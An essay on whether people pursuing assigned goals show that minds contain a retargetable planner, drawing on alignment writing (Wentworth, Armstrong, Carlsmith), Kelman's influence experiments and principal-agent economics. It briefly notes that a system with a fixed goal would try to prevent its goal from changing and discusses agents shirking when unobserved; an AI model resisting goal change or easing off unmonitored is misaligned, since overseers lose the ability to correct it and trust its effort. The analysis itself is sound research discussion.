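# Do People Who Work Toward Assigned Goals Show That Human Intelligence Can Be Pointed at Any Goal?

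## The argument from people who pursue other people's goals

Most adults spend much of their working lives pursuing assigned goals, which are goals set by someone else, such as an employer, commander or client. A lawyer argues the client's side, and a soldier takes the hill an officer chose. People often pursue such goals skillfully, including goals they would never have thought of themselves. Some writers on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) conclude that the human mind contains a general planning process that accepts almost any goal. A rival interpretation is that people keep their own motives, such as pay or a sense of duty, and do the assigned work to satisfy them.

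### One employee's task list

In *What's General-Purpose Search*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) starts from the job of Benito, who works on the web forum LessWrong. Over a couple of years, Benito had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, set the forum's moderation policies, ship books abroad in time for Christmas, settle neighbours' complaints about a party and decide which of several hundred applicants to hire on trial. Wentworth infers that one can give people "pretty arbitrary goals" and they will work out how to reach them.

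Benito did most of these things only once and still did a decent job, which Wentworth could judge as a user of the forum. If Benito had shipped books every Christmas for ten years, a stored routine would explain the success, and nobody would need to posit a general planner.

Still, Benito is one man, and a satisfied user picked him because his job is so varied. His tasks vary enormously in kind, but they may not be far from what he already wanted. Nearly all of them serve one small community's website, offices and events, so somebody who cares about that community has his own reason to do each one. One task was to deal with people who were writing to a funder to get Benito defunded, which he presumably wanted to do anyway.

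### Retargetable search

Wentworth's claim concerns planning, as distinct from other abilities needed to solve a problem, such as gathering information and carrying out the plan. He defines a general-purpose search process as one that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Such a search is retargetable, meaning that the same planner can be used for a new goal. It doesn't have to work for every conceivable goal, which would be computationally infeasible for any planner.

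His example is route-finding. A standard algorithm called A* works on a map of places joined by roads, and takes a start and an end as its inputs. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle it does not write out thousands of complete routes and compare them. It builds up good routes to places in between, such as Sacramento or Portland, and at each step extends the route to whichever place *n* has the lowest value of

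*f(n) = g(n) + h(n)*

Here *g(n)* is the length of the best route found so far from Los Angeles to *n*, and *h(n)* is an estimate of the remaining distance from *n* to Seattle, such as the straight-line distance. To plan a different trip, the user changes the two endpoints but not the program.

Wentworth argues that a mind would have a retargetable planner because hard problems break into smaller problems of the same kind. Getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento as part of a longer trip is itself a route-finding problem. A planner that could handle only the full trip would need a separate planner for each leg, whereas a retargetable planner can run again with new endpoints. Similarly, someone who needs groceries first looks for a free hour, then for a shop near where they will be at that time, then for a way to get the frozen food home before it melts. Since the subproblems differ every time,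 the planner has to accept goals it has not been given before. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on the post, added that people and animals constantly face situations for which they could not have memorised a response, and that where failure is fatal, this puts direct pressure on them to be general.

But search is slow without heuristics (rules of thumb for where to look first), and heuristics are specialised. Straight-line distance, for example, helps in finding a route but not in moderating an online debate. If every new goal required new heuristics, a planner could accept any goal but pursue few of them well, and employees would lose their competence whenever their assignments changed.

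Wentworth has two replies. One is that general methods exist for producing heuristics. The best understood is relaxation, in which the solver ignores most of the constraints on a problem, solves the easy problem that is left, and uses its solution as a guide to the hard one. For example, if a maze had no walls, the shortest path would be a straight line. In the real maze, a searcher can still use straight-line distance to decide which corridors to try first.

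His other reply is that heuristics depend on the environment far more than on the goal. "Find a free slot first" is a good rule for a person with a crowded calendar, whether they are planning meetings, workouts, holidays or trips to the cinema. It would be a poor rule for somebody with endless free time, but what they are planning hardly matters. Wentworth's explanation is that everything a person does in an environment is subject to the same constraints: physical law, human law, limited money and limited hours. Usually the same few constraints limit what the person can do. So what a person learned while pursuing old goals remains useful for the new one, which would let competence carry over from assignment to assignment.

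A commenter on a slightly earlier post, Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), disputed this. The commenter pointed to the chess program Stockfish, which combines a retargetable search with heuristics that work only for winning. If its goal were changed to having as many pawns as possible, its judgement of positions and its endgame tables would become useless. The commenter thought people were similar, in that they can set out to build large cubes of iron but are much better at seeking status. Benito's tasks are fairly favourable examples for Wentworth's side, since nearly all of them involve scheduling, budgeting and persuasion. A job that depends mostly on a trained sense of what counts as good work would be a less favourable example.

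### Paperclips for pay, and a motivated society

Two older arguments also use people who pursue other people's goals. To see what these arguments establish, we need to distinguish instrumental goals from outermost goals. An instrumental goal is one that a person pursues because it serves another goal. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* gives the example of people who get into a car because they want to drive somewhere, not because they enjoy opening car doors. A person's outermost goal is the one that their other goals serve, and the one they use to judge those goals. Philosophers usually call it a final or terminal goal.

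Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the claim that a mind of any level of intelligence could pursue any kind of goal, includes a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose aliens credibly offered humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it made. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how many paperclips a policy would yield, or searching for a policy that yields a great many. They would also remember to grow food in the meantime. The argument is that if people who want the money can answer these questions, a mind that simply wanted paperclips could answer them just as easily.

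In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a philosopher then at Oxford, defended a narrower version of the thesis by listing what anyone who denies it has to believe. One such belief is that there is some goal that even a human society with ample resources and strong motivation could not achieve. He thought this ran against everything we know about human nature. In a footnote to a neighbouring claim, about a society that sets out to design a mind with a given goal, he allowed that the motivation might come simply from a powerful being that promises great rewards for success and destruction for failure.

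In both arguments, then, people have a human reason to pursue the assigned goal, and the Arbital entry uses nearly those words. If the aliens stopped paying, people would stop making paperclips. The examples show people working competently under payment or threat while their outermost goals stay the same. Neither author needs those goals to change, because both are arguing about which minds could exist and use a paid human workforce only as evidence that the planning problem is solvable. Critics dispute even that use of the evidence. In the comments on the Arbital entry, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that nobody understands such systems well enough to justify the 99% confidence he saw there. He suggested that a system's mid-level behaviour may have to reflect its goals, in which case there would be no generic behaviour to aim at an arbitrary target.

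Armstrong gives the example of having a gun to your head. Your final goal is not to be shot, and your instrumental goals become whatever the gunman wants, but your intelligence stays the same. Similarly, he says, some corporate employees will design weapons or write emotional press releases they don't believe at all, because they need the money for their own goals. He also observes that human instrumental goals are far more varied than human final goals, which is a good reason not to infer people's final goals from their instrumental ones.

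He also makes the stronger claim that a person in this position would soon adopt the imposed goals as their own. If that were generally true, it would bear directly on outermost goals. But his only support is the example of hostages with Stockholm syndrome, who come to side with their captors, and that is weak evidence about ordinary employment.

### Shah's question about who does the choosing

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked whether someone with tools to read and edit the brain could easily retarget an adult human's search. Shah expected not. Wentworth expected "basically 'yes'", although he thought the result would be quite different from a human. He cited Benito's list as evidence that humans clearly have a retargetable search process and that we retarget it all the time.

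Shah had already described two designs that Wentworth might have in mind. In one, a larger system contains a planning subroutine and decides which subgoals to pass to it. In the other, the whole system is a single search with a single goal. Wentworth said he meant roughly the first. Shah replied that some part of the system, or of the person, is then deciding how to retarget the search from moment to moment. Shah asked whether the proposal was to remove that part and put a fixed goal in its place, and, if this did no damage, why training had not already produced a system built that way.

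The question is central to the argument from employees. When Benito's employer asks him to find 13 beds, Benito first decides whether the request is worth his effort, and only then plans how to find them. What makes it worth his effort may be something quite selfish, or it may be loyalty.

Wentworth replied that a search that works on subproblems calls itself repeatedly, and each call has its own goal. The plan is to retarget only the "outermost call", which starts the others, and to leave the system free to set subgoals. Shah granted that a trained system could be built this way and saw no very strong reason for the plan to fail if it were. But Shah still expected real systems to be tuned to the domains they developed in, with search playing a minor role, and for that reason expected trouble with retargeting a human.

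Wentworth himself conceded that most people spend most of their time not really using the search process. They "mostly just operate out of cache", meaning that they reuse stored solutions, and when pressed they are unsure what to point the search at. A person whose search had one fixed target would pursue it single-mindedly, unlike normal people. So by Wentworth's own account, employing Benito does not have the effect on him that the edit would.

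### The argument in steps, and its two conclusions

Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A principal can give a person a goal from a very wide range, including goals that the person has never pursued before.
2. The person often works out how to reach it, and does a decent job at the first attempt.
3. These goals differ too much for a separate stored routine to explain each success.
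4. So people have a general planner that accepts many different goals as subgoals. Call this the planning claim.
5. What holds for the subgoals holds for the goal at the top: it too is an input, which something could replace without disturbing the planner.
6. So a person's outermost goal can itself be swapped, leaving competence intact. Call this the goal-slot claim.

Steps 1 to 3 give the planning claim decent support, provided that it is about "many" goals and not "any" goal. *Goal-completeness is like Turing-completeness for AGI*, a later post that makes a similar argument, calls humans "goal-complete" because they can often steer the future towards whatever goal one specifies. A commenter named Razied objected that nearly all goals, in the mathematical sense, specify a place for every atom in the universe ("atom 1 here, atom 2 there"), and that a person does no better than chance when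 averaged over all of them. The planning claim is about goals that one person can describe to another, and stating this limit does not weaken it.

The goal-slot claim depends on step 5, which nothing in Benito's list supports. Wentworth expects a retargetable planner because it would be useful on subproblems, but that usefulness is only a reason to expect a planner that accepts subgoals.

Alignment researchers care which claim is true because Wentworth built a proposal on the stronger one. Under it, engineers would find the search process inside an AI system, find the system's internal concept of the target they want, such as the user's intention, and point the search at that concept. If goals and planning are that separable, the method prevents the system from ending up with an unintended goal, though people must still choose the right target, and the system would pursue a wrong one just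 as competently. If only the planning claim holds, doing varied tasks well is weak evidence of a system's ultimate goal, since an employee who works purely for the money also does them well. If goals and skills are intertwined, changing the goal may damage the skill.

Joe Carlsmith, who writes on AI risk, takes the tangled picture of human minds seriously. His *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a clean picture, in which a "goal slot" is separate from a "goal-pursuing engine", and places people somewhere between that and a jumble of local habits and impulses. He agrees that people given an arbitrary task can often make a decent first attempt. But in one of his hypothetical cases, two equally able people apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages so he can donate them to animal-welfare charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or the money and simply loves doing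 the work efficiently. Carlsmith expects Fred to do the job better, because Bob will be distracted by horror and gentler than the job requires. Bob plans toward the assigned goal, but his own values still affect his work. Carlsmith also gives real counterexamples, such as spies who serve capably in governments they despise.

People may also have no fixed outermost goal to swap. The blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, describes human abilities as general tools that can serve many subgoals, with no permanent goal above them. This account includes the planning claim but not the goal slot. People's goals change over the years, and people often welcome the change, whereas a system with one fixed goal would try to prevent it. *On Goal-Models* (2026) suggests a person's identity as a candidate for the outermost position and adds that when many people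 hold a suitable identity, they can act in concert. An employer or an army might then reach the top of a person's goals through identification (coming to see oneself as a member of the group) or through a compliance motive (a lasting desire to do what a legitimate authority expects).

These possibilities predict different behaviour when nobody is checking. *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency* (2026) recasts instrumental goals as searches that a parent process starts and keeps under control, because an uncontrolled search would usually work against its parent. If an assigned goal is controlled in this way, a person should stop pursuing it once it no longer serves the purpose they took it on for. An employee who wants only the wage should start shirking where the employer cannot see, while one who has adopted the goal as their own should keep working.

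## Four explanations of how a person takes on a goal

Suppose the director of a mail-order firm tells a manager to cut the average delivery time from five days to three. The manager has never thought much about delivery times. A year later, the average is three days. At least four explanations fit what she did, and they differ on what she wanted while doing it.

The replacement explanation, which applies the goal-slot claim to an office worker, is that the instruction replaced her outermost goal. On this account, she came to want short delivery times above everything, and she judged the rest of her life, including her salary and sleep, by whether it got parcels to customers sooner.

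The instrumental explanation is that she wanted a bonus, a promotion or job security, and saw that meeting the target would get it. Her outermost goals did not change. If the firm had paid her to slow deliveries down, she would have done that instead.

According to the compliance explanation, the manager acts on a compliance motive, meaning that meeting the director's expectations is part of what she wants rather than a way to get something else. The director decides what she works on, which is delivery times this year and might be packaging costs next year. Herbert Simon's "docility", a readiness to learn from other people and go along with them, is a similar idea.

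According to the identification explanation, she has come to see herself as part of the firm and cares how it does. She wants faster deliveries partly for their own sake, much as a fan wants the team to win. She also keeps her other goals, such as earning her wages and going home at six.

In all four cases, she has to find out where the five days go. Perhaps parcels sit in the warehouse over the weekend, so she needs a Saturday shift and has to find people willing to work it. She has probably never had these subgoals before, and the same planner could handle them whether she cares about the parcels, her bonus, the director or the firm. Her success therefore supports the planning claim under every explanation, but gives us no reason to prefer one explanation over another.

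### When the behaviour stops

A better clue is what would make her stop. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman built a theory of social influence around this clue in the 1950s and looked back on it in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006). He argued that people who go along with someone to get a reward or approval do so only while that person can observe them, directly or indirectly. People who go along because the relationship is part of how they define themselves continue unobserved, as long as they have the relationship in mind. People who go along because the request fits their own values continue even when they are unobserved and not thinking about the relationship.

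In an experiment published in 1958, Kelman played Black college freshmen one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. Depending on the interview, the speaker came across as having power over things the students needed, as attractive, as credible, or as none of these. The students then answered three questionnaires: one under the speaker's surveillance, one without surveillance but with the speaker fresh in their minds, and one with neither. Students who heard the powerful speaker showed a change of attitude only under surveillance. With the attractive speaker, the change depended on having the speaker in mind, and with the credible speaker, it depended on neither. The experiment measured opinions after a single recording, which is very different from a year's work in a warehouse, but the same method can be used there, by varying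 the conditions and seeing when the effort disappears.

Kelman's categories don't quite match the four explanations. His "compliance" covers working for a reward and working for approval, so it overlaps with both the instrumental and compliance explanations. His third process adds another complication, because a manager who has always hated keeping customers waiting would gladly cut delivery times with no bonus and nobody watching, even though her outermost goals hadn't changed. In the firm's records she would look just like a manager who had come to identify with the firm.

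### Approval as an immediate reward

The compliance explanation must account for why people do the dull early work of a year-long project when the director's praise comes only at the end, if at all. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for what it implies about AI safety, proposes a mechanism in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). He views the brain as a learning system driven by reward signals, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. One such signal, which he calls "Approval Reward", makes people feel good when someone who matters to them feels good about them or what they are doing, and bad when that person feels bad about either.

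People can set off this signal on their own. *Social drives 2* (2025), the earlier post in which Byrnes describes the mechanism in detail, argues that imagining an admired person's reaction gives a weaker version of the real reward, but immediately and without effort. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if some people did this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing.

This would explain how people begin long plans. Byrnes's example is an 18-year-old who decides to become a doctor in 15 years and signs up for a chemistry class. The student has never been a doctor, so no past reward for being one can be driving the choice. Byrnes claims that what makes the class attractive now is almost always approval, real or imagined. He says the same about someone saving for a car, who feels proud of the plan from the first week and probably tells friends about it. Likewise, when the manager spends her first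 week copying dispatch dates into a spreadsheet, she can picture the director looking at the finished chart, which rewards her the same day.

The same mechanism would make her deferential, since she cares whether the director would approve even when he isn't there. It would also make her fairly relaxed about changing her goals. Someone who plans purely by consequences and wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep wanting that until it is cured, because if she stopped wanting it she would stop working on it. Byrnes thinks people mostly endorse their own desires for a different reason, which is roughly that those desires would impress their friends and idols. The mechanism therefore wouldn't keep her from changing her goals if those people would admire the change.

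Byrnes allows for exceptions. A wish to impress a particular person next month is a goal about the future, so someone who has it has the usual reason to protect it. Approval also influences whom people admire, which can make their desires slightly harder to change. These exceptions fit the compliance explanation well, because they allow the assigned goal to change easily while the wish for approval persists.

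All this is a hypothesis. Byrnes attributes the reward to a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and says that, as far as he knows, scientists have not yet discovered some of the cell groups it would need. The behaviour itself has support that doesn't depend on this circuit. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a human capacity to pick up whatever rules prevail locally, follow them and punish people who break them. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history.

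One reader of the December post complained that a concept that explains saving for a car could be stretched to cover a huge range of human behaviour, and that it was unclear what the concept predicted that a rival account wouldn't. Another reader answered that psychologists already accept that social reward motivates people, and that the open question is how much. That is fair, but it doesn't resolve the complaint, because we can't predict what this manager will do from a motive that nearly everyone has to some degree.

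A different commenter thought that people saving for a car might just enjoy making progress, and mentioned ageing parents who had taken up exercise only partly to win their child's approval. Byrnes agreed that approval is one of dozens of innate drives and that others can also sustain a plan. For example, a hungry person may drive off to buy food while feeling embarrassed about it. This is a real concession, because the post had attributed almost every first step to a desire for approval. Other drives can also start work on an assigned goal, so a manager who likes logistics puzzles can open the spreadsheet without thinking of the director.

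Another suggestion was that people learn to seek approval because it is useful. Someone in good standing with the neighbours is more likely to get help when things go wrong unexpectedly. If so, approval is a means to other things, and the compliance explanation becomes a version of the instrumental one. Byrnes replied that people drop a useful rule of thumb in cases where they understand it doesn't apply, as when he goes out in snow without boots. But they still care about admiration, he said, even when they know nothing will come of it. He also noted that such behaviour begins early in life. The disagreement could be tested with a manager who retires on Friday and needs no reference. If Byrnes is right, she should still care what the director thinks of her.

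The manager has to respect her director for this to work, though. If she despised the director, she would have to work for the money instead. One commenter remarked that people don't care whether birds support their choice of lunch, and *Social drives 2* likewise lists seeing someone as an enemy, or as unimportant, among the conditions that can switch off the reward.

### What people protect while pursuing a means

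The explanations also differ over what the manager would be willing to damage to reach her target. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell imagine someone whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake. The baker would not care if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done. But if the baker runs out of cocoa powder, getting more becomes an instrumental goal, and smashing the eggs in the rush to the shop would matter because the cake needs eggs. An instrumental goal therefore carries an implicit limit, which is that pursuing it should not make the other things you need much harder to get.

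Wentworth and Lorell's next example is a chef who cares only about a restaurant's long-term success. When a customer orders a cake, baking it is a means to that success. The chef doesn't know what people will order tomorrow, so he avoids wasting ingredients that other dishes might need. Other chefs are working too, so he puts the leftover eggs where they will look for them. Wentworth and Lorell stress that this considerate behaviour requires nothing extra, since it follows from treating the cake as a means.

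The argument predicts that employees will show restraint to protect whatever they ultimately want. A manager who works for her pay and career won't ruin her health or reputation to save half a day on deliveries. If she could hit the target by chartering planes, but the cost would come out of her bonus or the director would blame her, she wouldn't charter them. If the cost came out of another department's budget and nobody would trace it to her, then under the instrumental explanation she would have no reason to hold back. Wentworth and Lorell concede a similar point about their chef, who might not mind harming a taxi driver in another city.

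The chef is considerate because his outermost goal is the restaurant's success, which makes him a clear case of identification. A commenter objected that the chefs would coordinate simply because they share the same ends, and asked why the restaurant had no owner. Wentworth replied that the idea was more about subgoals than separate chefs, and that he hoped many different outermost goals would lead to roughly the same limits. That hope is only partly plausible in a workplace. Nearly everyone in a firm benefits from working equipment and a solvent employer, but a manager whose bonus depends on one figure still gains by taking more than her share of the budget.

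If shortening delivery times had become her outermost goal, she would charter the planes, exhaust the drivers and spend her own savings on couriers. She would hold back only where the damage would slow later deliveries.

### Predictions

Suppose the firm starts its clock when a parcel leaves the warehouse. The manager could then improve the figure by holding parcels back until a fast van was free, though no customer would get a parcel sooner. This detail helps to separate the explanations, which make the following predictions about a manager with only one of the four motives, all else equal.

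| Change | Replacement | Instrumental | Compliance | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm pays more for results | No change, as she was already doing all she could | She works harder | Little change, unless the bonus reveals what the director wants most | Little change |
| Nobody can check her work | No change | She eases off | She eases off somewhat, but imagined approval still counts | She keeps going while she thinks of herself as part of the firm |
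| The firm gains more from each day saved, and her pay stays the same | No change | No change | No change, unless the director expects more | She works harder |
| The goal offends her other values | She goes ahead anyway | She asks a higher price | She goes ahead if the order seems legitimate | She goes ahead if it fits what the firm stands for |
| The director gives her a different goal | She resists | She switches when the pay does | She switches when the director says so | She switches if the new goal also helps the firm |
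| She finds the loophole in the measure | She uses it only if the figure itself has become her goal | She uses it if she can get away with it | She uses it if she thinks the director would approve | She leaves it alone |

The compliance entry on offensive goals is based on Kelman's account of authority. In that account, a legitimate authority has to persuade subordinates that a task is required, but not that they would enjoy it. Its right to make demands covers only certain matters, so a director may set delivery targets but may not tell the manager how to vote.

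### Reassignment

Everyday experience counts against the replacement explanation on one of these points. Suppose that in June, with the average delivery time at four days, the director moves the manager to packaging costs. If short delivery times are her outermost goal, the move is terrible news, because packaging doesn't matter to her and nobody may be left to finish the work that does. We would expect her to delay the handover and keep calling the carriers in secret. But most employees in her place complain a little and start on packaging.

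Perhaps someone who held the goal as final wouldn't have to resist. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require anyone to preserve a goal. Once the manager has given up short delivery times, she isn't neglecting the means to any goal she still has. But this shows only that giving up the goal needn't be irrational. If she hears on Friday that the director will move her on Monday, she still wants short delivery times on Friday, and staying where she is remains a good way to get them, so she has a reason to resist. It would be strange if employees in that position hardly ever acted on that reason.

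A defender of replacement could also reply that the slot is controlled from outside. When a user types a new destination into a route planner, the program replaces the old one. If a director's instructions set the manager's outermost goal in the same way, she would switch at once and without resistance, as real employees do.

The comparison fails because the route planner's map contains only roads and places, not the user or the chance that the user will want to go somewhere else. The manager knows about the director and the chance of being reassigned, and often hears of a reorganisation weeks ahead. According to the planning claim, she can plan for a huge variety of subgoals, and "stop the director from moving me" is an ordinary one. So the reply works only if every change comes without warning, or if something prevents her from planning about her own reassignment. The argument from employees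 gives no reason to expect that anything would prevent this.

The slot would also have to be selective. If the director of a rival firm rang the manager and told her to slow her deliveries down, she would ignore him, and she would probably refuse her own director if he stopped paying her. She has some basis for accepting or refusing instructions, which she had before she was assigned delivery times and will still have after she finishes with packaging. Shah asks who does the choosing, and the likely answers here are her interest in pay, her sense of who has the right to direct her, and her attachment to the firm. Any of these fits the definition of an outermost goal better than the delivery target does, because she uses it to judge each assigned goal and it outlasts them. Once the defender of replacement explains why only some people can write to the slot, the account becomes one of the other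 explanations.

The defender could still say that the sorting is a reflex that signs of authority trigger, with no motive behind it. Stanley Milgram's "agentic state", in which people see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes, is roughly this kind of proposal. But if the sorting were purely a reflex, people would have nothing to bargain over, and employees do bargain over which assignments they'll take and for how much pay.

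Easy reassignment also doesn't rule out a slower kind of replacement, in which someone works toward one goal for decades and can't give it up. But resisting reassignment wouldn't prove that this had happened. An engineer who fights the cancellation of her project may be protecting her reputation, or may believe the firm is making a mistake.

### Overlapping predictions

Even if we set replacement aside, the other three explanations predict that people are easy to reassign, because a salary, a boss's expectations and loyalty to a firm can all carry over from one task to the next.

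Effort that nobody can observe is also ambiguous. It is consistent with identification, with a manager having privately agreed with the goal from the start, and to some extent even with compliance. According to *Social drives 2*, people feel at least a slight pull toward doing what a friend would want even when they are sure the friend will never find out, though they may still give in to temptation.

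If people respond to pay, that shows pay matters to them, but not that they have no other motives. Kelman expects nearly everyone to have all of his orientations to some degree. In a 1976 survey of Bostonians, he and Lee Hamilton found two groups that were both inclined to obey orders from the authorities, one because they saw obedience as a practical necessity and the other because they saw it as a citizen's moral duty. A researcher who recorded only whether people would obey could not have distinguished the two groups.

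Raising the firm's gain and seeing whether people work harder seems to be the best test for identification, since neither a fixed wage nor a fixed instruction gives them a reason to respond. But a manager may also work harder because she expects a growing firm to promote her, or because she assumes the director wants more effort when more is at stake. A researcher would therefore have to hold constant the worker's pay and prospects, what the boss expects of her and what anyone can see. Even then, finding no change in effort would not rule identification out, because some people get a warm glow from contributing that doesn't grow with the size of the benefit, and would work just as hard for a small gain as for a large one.

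## Economic models of hidden effort and competing tasks

Economists express the instrumental explanation mathematically in principal-agent theory. They assume that a worker likes money, dislikes risk and, beyond some point, dislikes effort, and that taking a job doesn't change these preferences. An employer who wants her to pursue an assigned goal must therefore offer a contract that makes pursuing it worthwhile for her.

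Adam Smith had already raised the worry behind the theory in 1776, when he wrote that company directors, who manage other people's money, could not be expected to watch over it as anxiously as business partners watch over their own. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) quotes him at the start of a general account of the problem. It defines an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. If each tries to get as much as possible of what they want, the agent will sometimes have reason to act against the principal's interest.

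Jensen and Meckling divided the resulting costs into three parts. The principal spends money on monitoring, which they defined to include budgets, rules and pay schemes as well as inspection. The agent may spend money on guarantees of good conduct, which they called bonding. The residual loss is whatever the principal still loses through the agent's choices. At the mail-order firm, an audit of dispatch dates would be monitoring, and the manager's promise to repay her bonus if the audit found false dates would be bonding. The residual loss would include the days she could have saved but didn't bother to.

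Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, modelled the conflict as an optimisation problem. The worker's utility is the utility of her pay minus the disutility of her effort. Since only she bears the disutility of effort, while the employer has a claim on the output, the two have an "inherent difference in objectives". The employer looks for the most profitable contract that meets two conditions. First, the worker must expect to do at least as well as in her best alternative job, or she won't sign. Second, the effort the employer is counting on must be the effort she would choose for herself, given the contract's pay terms.

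One of Holmström's examples is a machine repairman. The more effort he makes, the longer the machine runs on average before it breaks down, but the owner sees only how long it ran. If the owner could watch the repair, the best contract would pay a flat 1/4 for an effort of 1. Since the owner can't, the pay has to depend on the running time. It starts at 1/16 if the machine breaks down at once and rises the longer the machine runs. Under this contract, the repairman's effort drops from 1 to 1/2.

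In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) pointed out that such contracts reward and punish results as if the employer were using them to infer the worker's effort. This is odd because in the model the employer already knows how hard he tried. The worker's preferences are fixed and she knows them, so she can easily predict what he will do under any contract she offers.

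### A bonus on noisy output

The lecture also solves a simpler version of the model, in which pay rises with output at a constant rate. Suppose the firm pays its delivery manager a salary *s* plus a bonus *b* for each unit of output *x*, where a unit is a fixed improvement in delivery times worth 1 to the firm. Output is her effort *e* plus luck, such as the weather, which averages zero and has variance σ². Effort costs her *c·e²/2*, so each extra bit of effort is harder than the one before. Her dislike of risk is measured by *r*.

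A constant rate per sale gives a salesperson the same reason to make the next sale whatever has happened so far. If she instead gets a lump sum for reaching a monthly target, she gains nothing from another sale once she has reached the target or fallen hopelessly behind, so she may push sales into the next month.

Under such a contract, the job is worth as much to the manager as a certain sum of

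*s + b·e − c·e²/2 − r·b²·σ²/2*

The last term is what the risk costs her. Her pay varies with luck, with variance *b²·σ²*, and a larger bonus rate makes it vary more. She chooses her effort to make the whole sum as large as possible. A little more effort brings in *b* per unit and costs *c·e* per unit, so she stops where the two are equal:

*e = b/c*

Her salary does not affect this choice, though it does affect whether she takes the job.

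The firm keeps the output minus her pay, which on average comes to *e − s − b·e*. If we add the firm's gain to hers, the payments cancel, because what one side pays the other receives:

*e − c·e²/2 − r·b²·σ²/2*

Both sides want this total to be as large as possible, since they can divide it however they like by adjusting the salary. Replacing *e* with *b/c* gives

*b/c − b²/(2c) − r·b²·σ²/2*

A small increase in the bonus rate changes this by *1/c − b/c − r·b·σ²* per unit of increase. The total is largest where that is zero, which is at

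*b = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²)*

For example, let *c* = 1, *r* = 2 and σ² = 0.5. The best bonus rate and the manager's effort are then both 0.5. If the firm could see her effort, it would pay her a flat sum for an effort of 1, the point at which a little more effort costs her as much as it produces.

| Contract | Effort | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
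| Bonus rate of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Bonus rate of 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flat pay for visible effort | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

At a bonus rate of 1, she puts in full effort, but the burden of the effort and the risk together cancels out the value of everything she produces. The bonus rate should be lower when luck affects the results more. With σ² = 2, for instance, the best rate falls to 0.2.

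The formula *e = b/c* yields several of the instrumental explanation's predictions, since her effort depends on the bonus rate and not on the firm's gain. The formula also has no term for deliveries, so she would put in the same effort if the same bonus were tied to packaging costs, provided the work was no harder for her.

The model can also handle work that offends the worker, by counting the offence as part of the cost of effort. Carlsmith's Bob, who loves animals and works on a factory farm for the wages, would have a higher *c* than his colleague Fred. If Bob's *c* were 2 and Fred's were 1, Bob would make half the effort at any given bonus rate, and the farm would have to pay him double the rate to get the same effort from him. But the model treats effort as a single number. It assumes that the manager can find out where the five days go if she wants to, and does not describe how. So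 even if the model fit real workplaces perfectly, we would learn nothing new about the planning claim.

### Speed and care

The formula implies that anyone on a fixed wage should do nothing, yet many people on fixed wages do their jobs. To explain why such contracts are so common, Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, changed the model in two ways. The worker now has several tasks that compete for her time. She also doesn't mind working up to a point, and may even enjoy it, so the employer needs to offer an incentive only for effort beyond that point.

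Suppose the delivery manager divides her effort between speed, *e₁*, and care, *e₂*, which covers sound packing and polite answers to complaints. The firm can measure speed perfectly, so luck and risk no longer matter, but it cannot measure care. Her effort costs her

*(e₁ + e₂ − 1)²/2*

She doesn't mind exerting one unit of effort in total, but doing less bores her and doing more tires her. The value of her work to the firm is *√(e₁·e₂)*, which is zero if she completely neglects either task, since customers have no use for a vase that arrives early but broken.

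With flat pay, she supplies exactly one unit of effort, because that minimizes her cost. The cost depends only on her total effort, so she is willing to split it however the firm asks. If the firm asks for half a unit on each task, the value is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5.

Now the firm adds a bonus of 0.2 for each unit of speed. She chooses her efforts to maximise

*0.2·e₁ − (e₁ + e₂ − 1)²/2*

An hour costs her the same on either task, but only speed pays, so she puts nothing into care. She increases her effort on speed until a little more would cost her as much as it pays, which happens when *e₁ − 1* = 0.2. Her total effort is then 1.2, which is 20% more than before, but the value of her work has fallen from 0.5 to √(1.2 × 0) = 0. The firm pays her a bonus of 0.24, which leaves her 0.22 ahead after the cost of the extra effort. She would have gained only 0.1 by keeping to the equal split.

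A smaller bonus would hardly help. At 0.01 she would supply 1.01 units, again all on speed. Holmström and Milgrom proved the general result for a building contractor working on a home. The best bonus rate is zero if the unmeasured side of the job is essential and the tasks compete for time in this way. That holds even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, so the reason for weak incentives differs from the one in the single-task model, where they protected the worker from bad luck.

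Their explanation fits a pattern in building contracts. Homeowners seldom include a bonus for finishing on time in a remodelling contract, though delays can be miserable, while contracts for commercial buildings often have such clauses. Holmström and Milgrom attribute the difference to commercial work being more standardised, which lets the buyer specify and check its quality. They also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners keep changing their plans and each change would void the agreed date.

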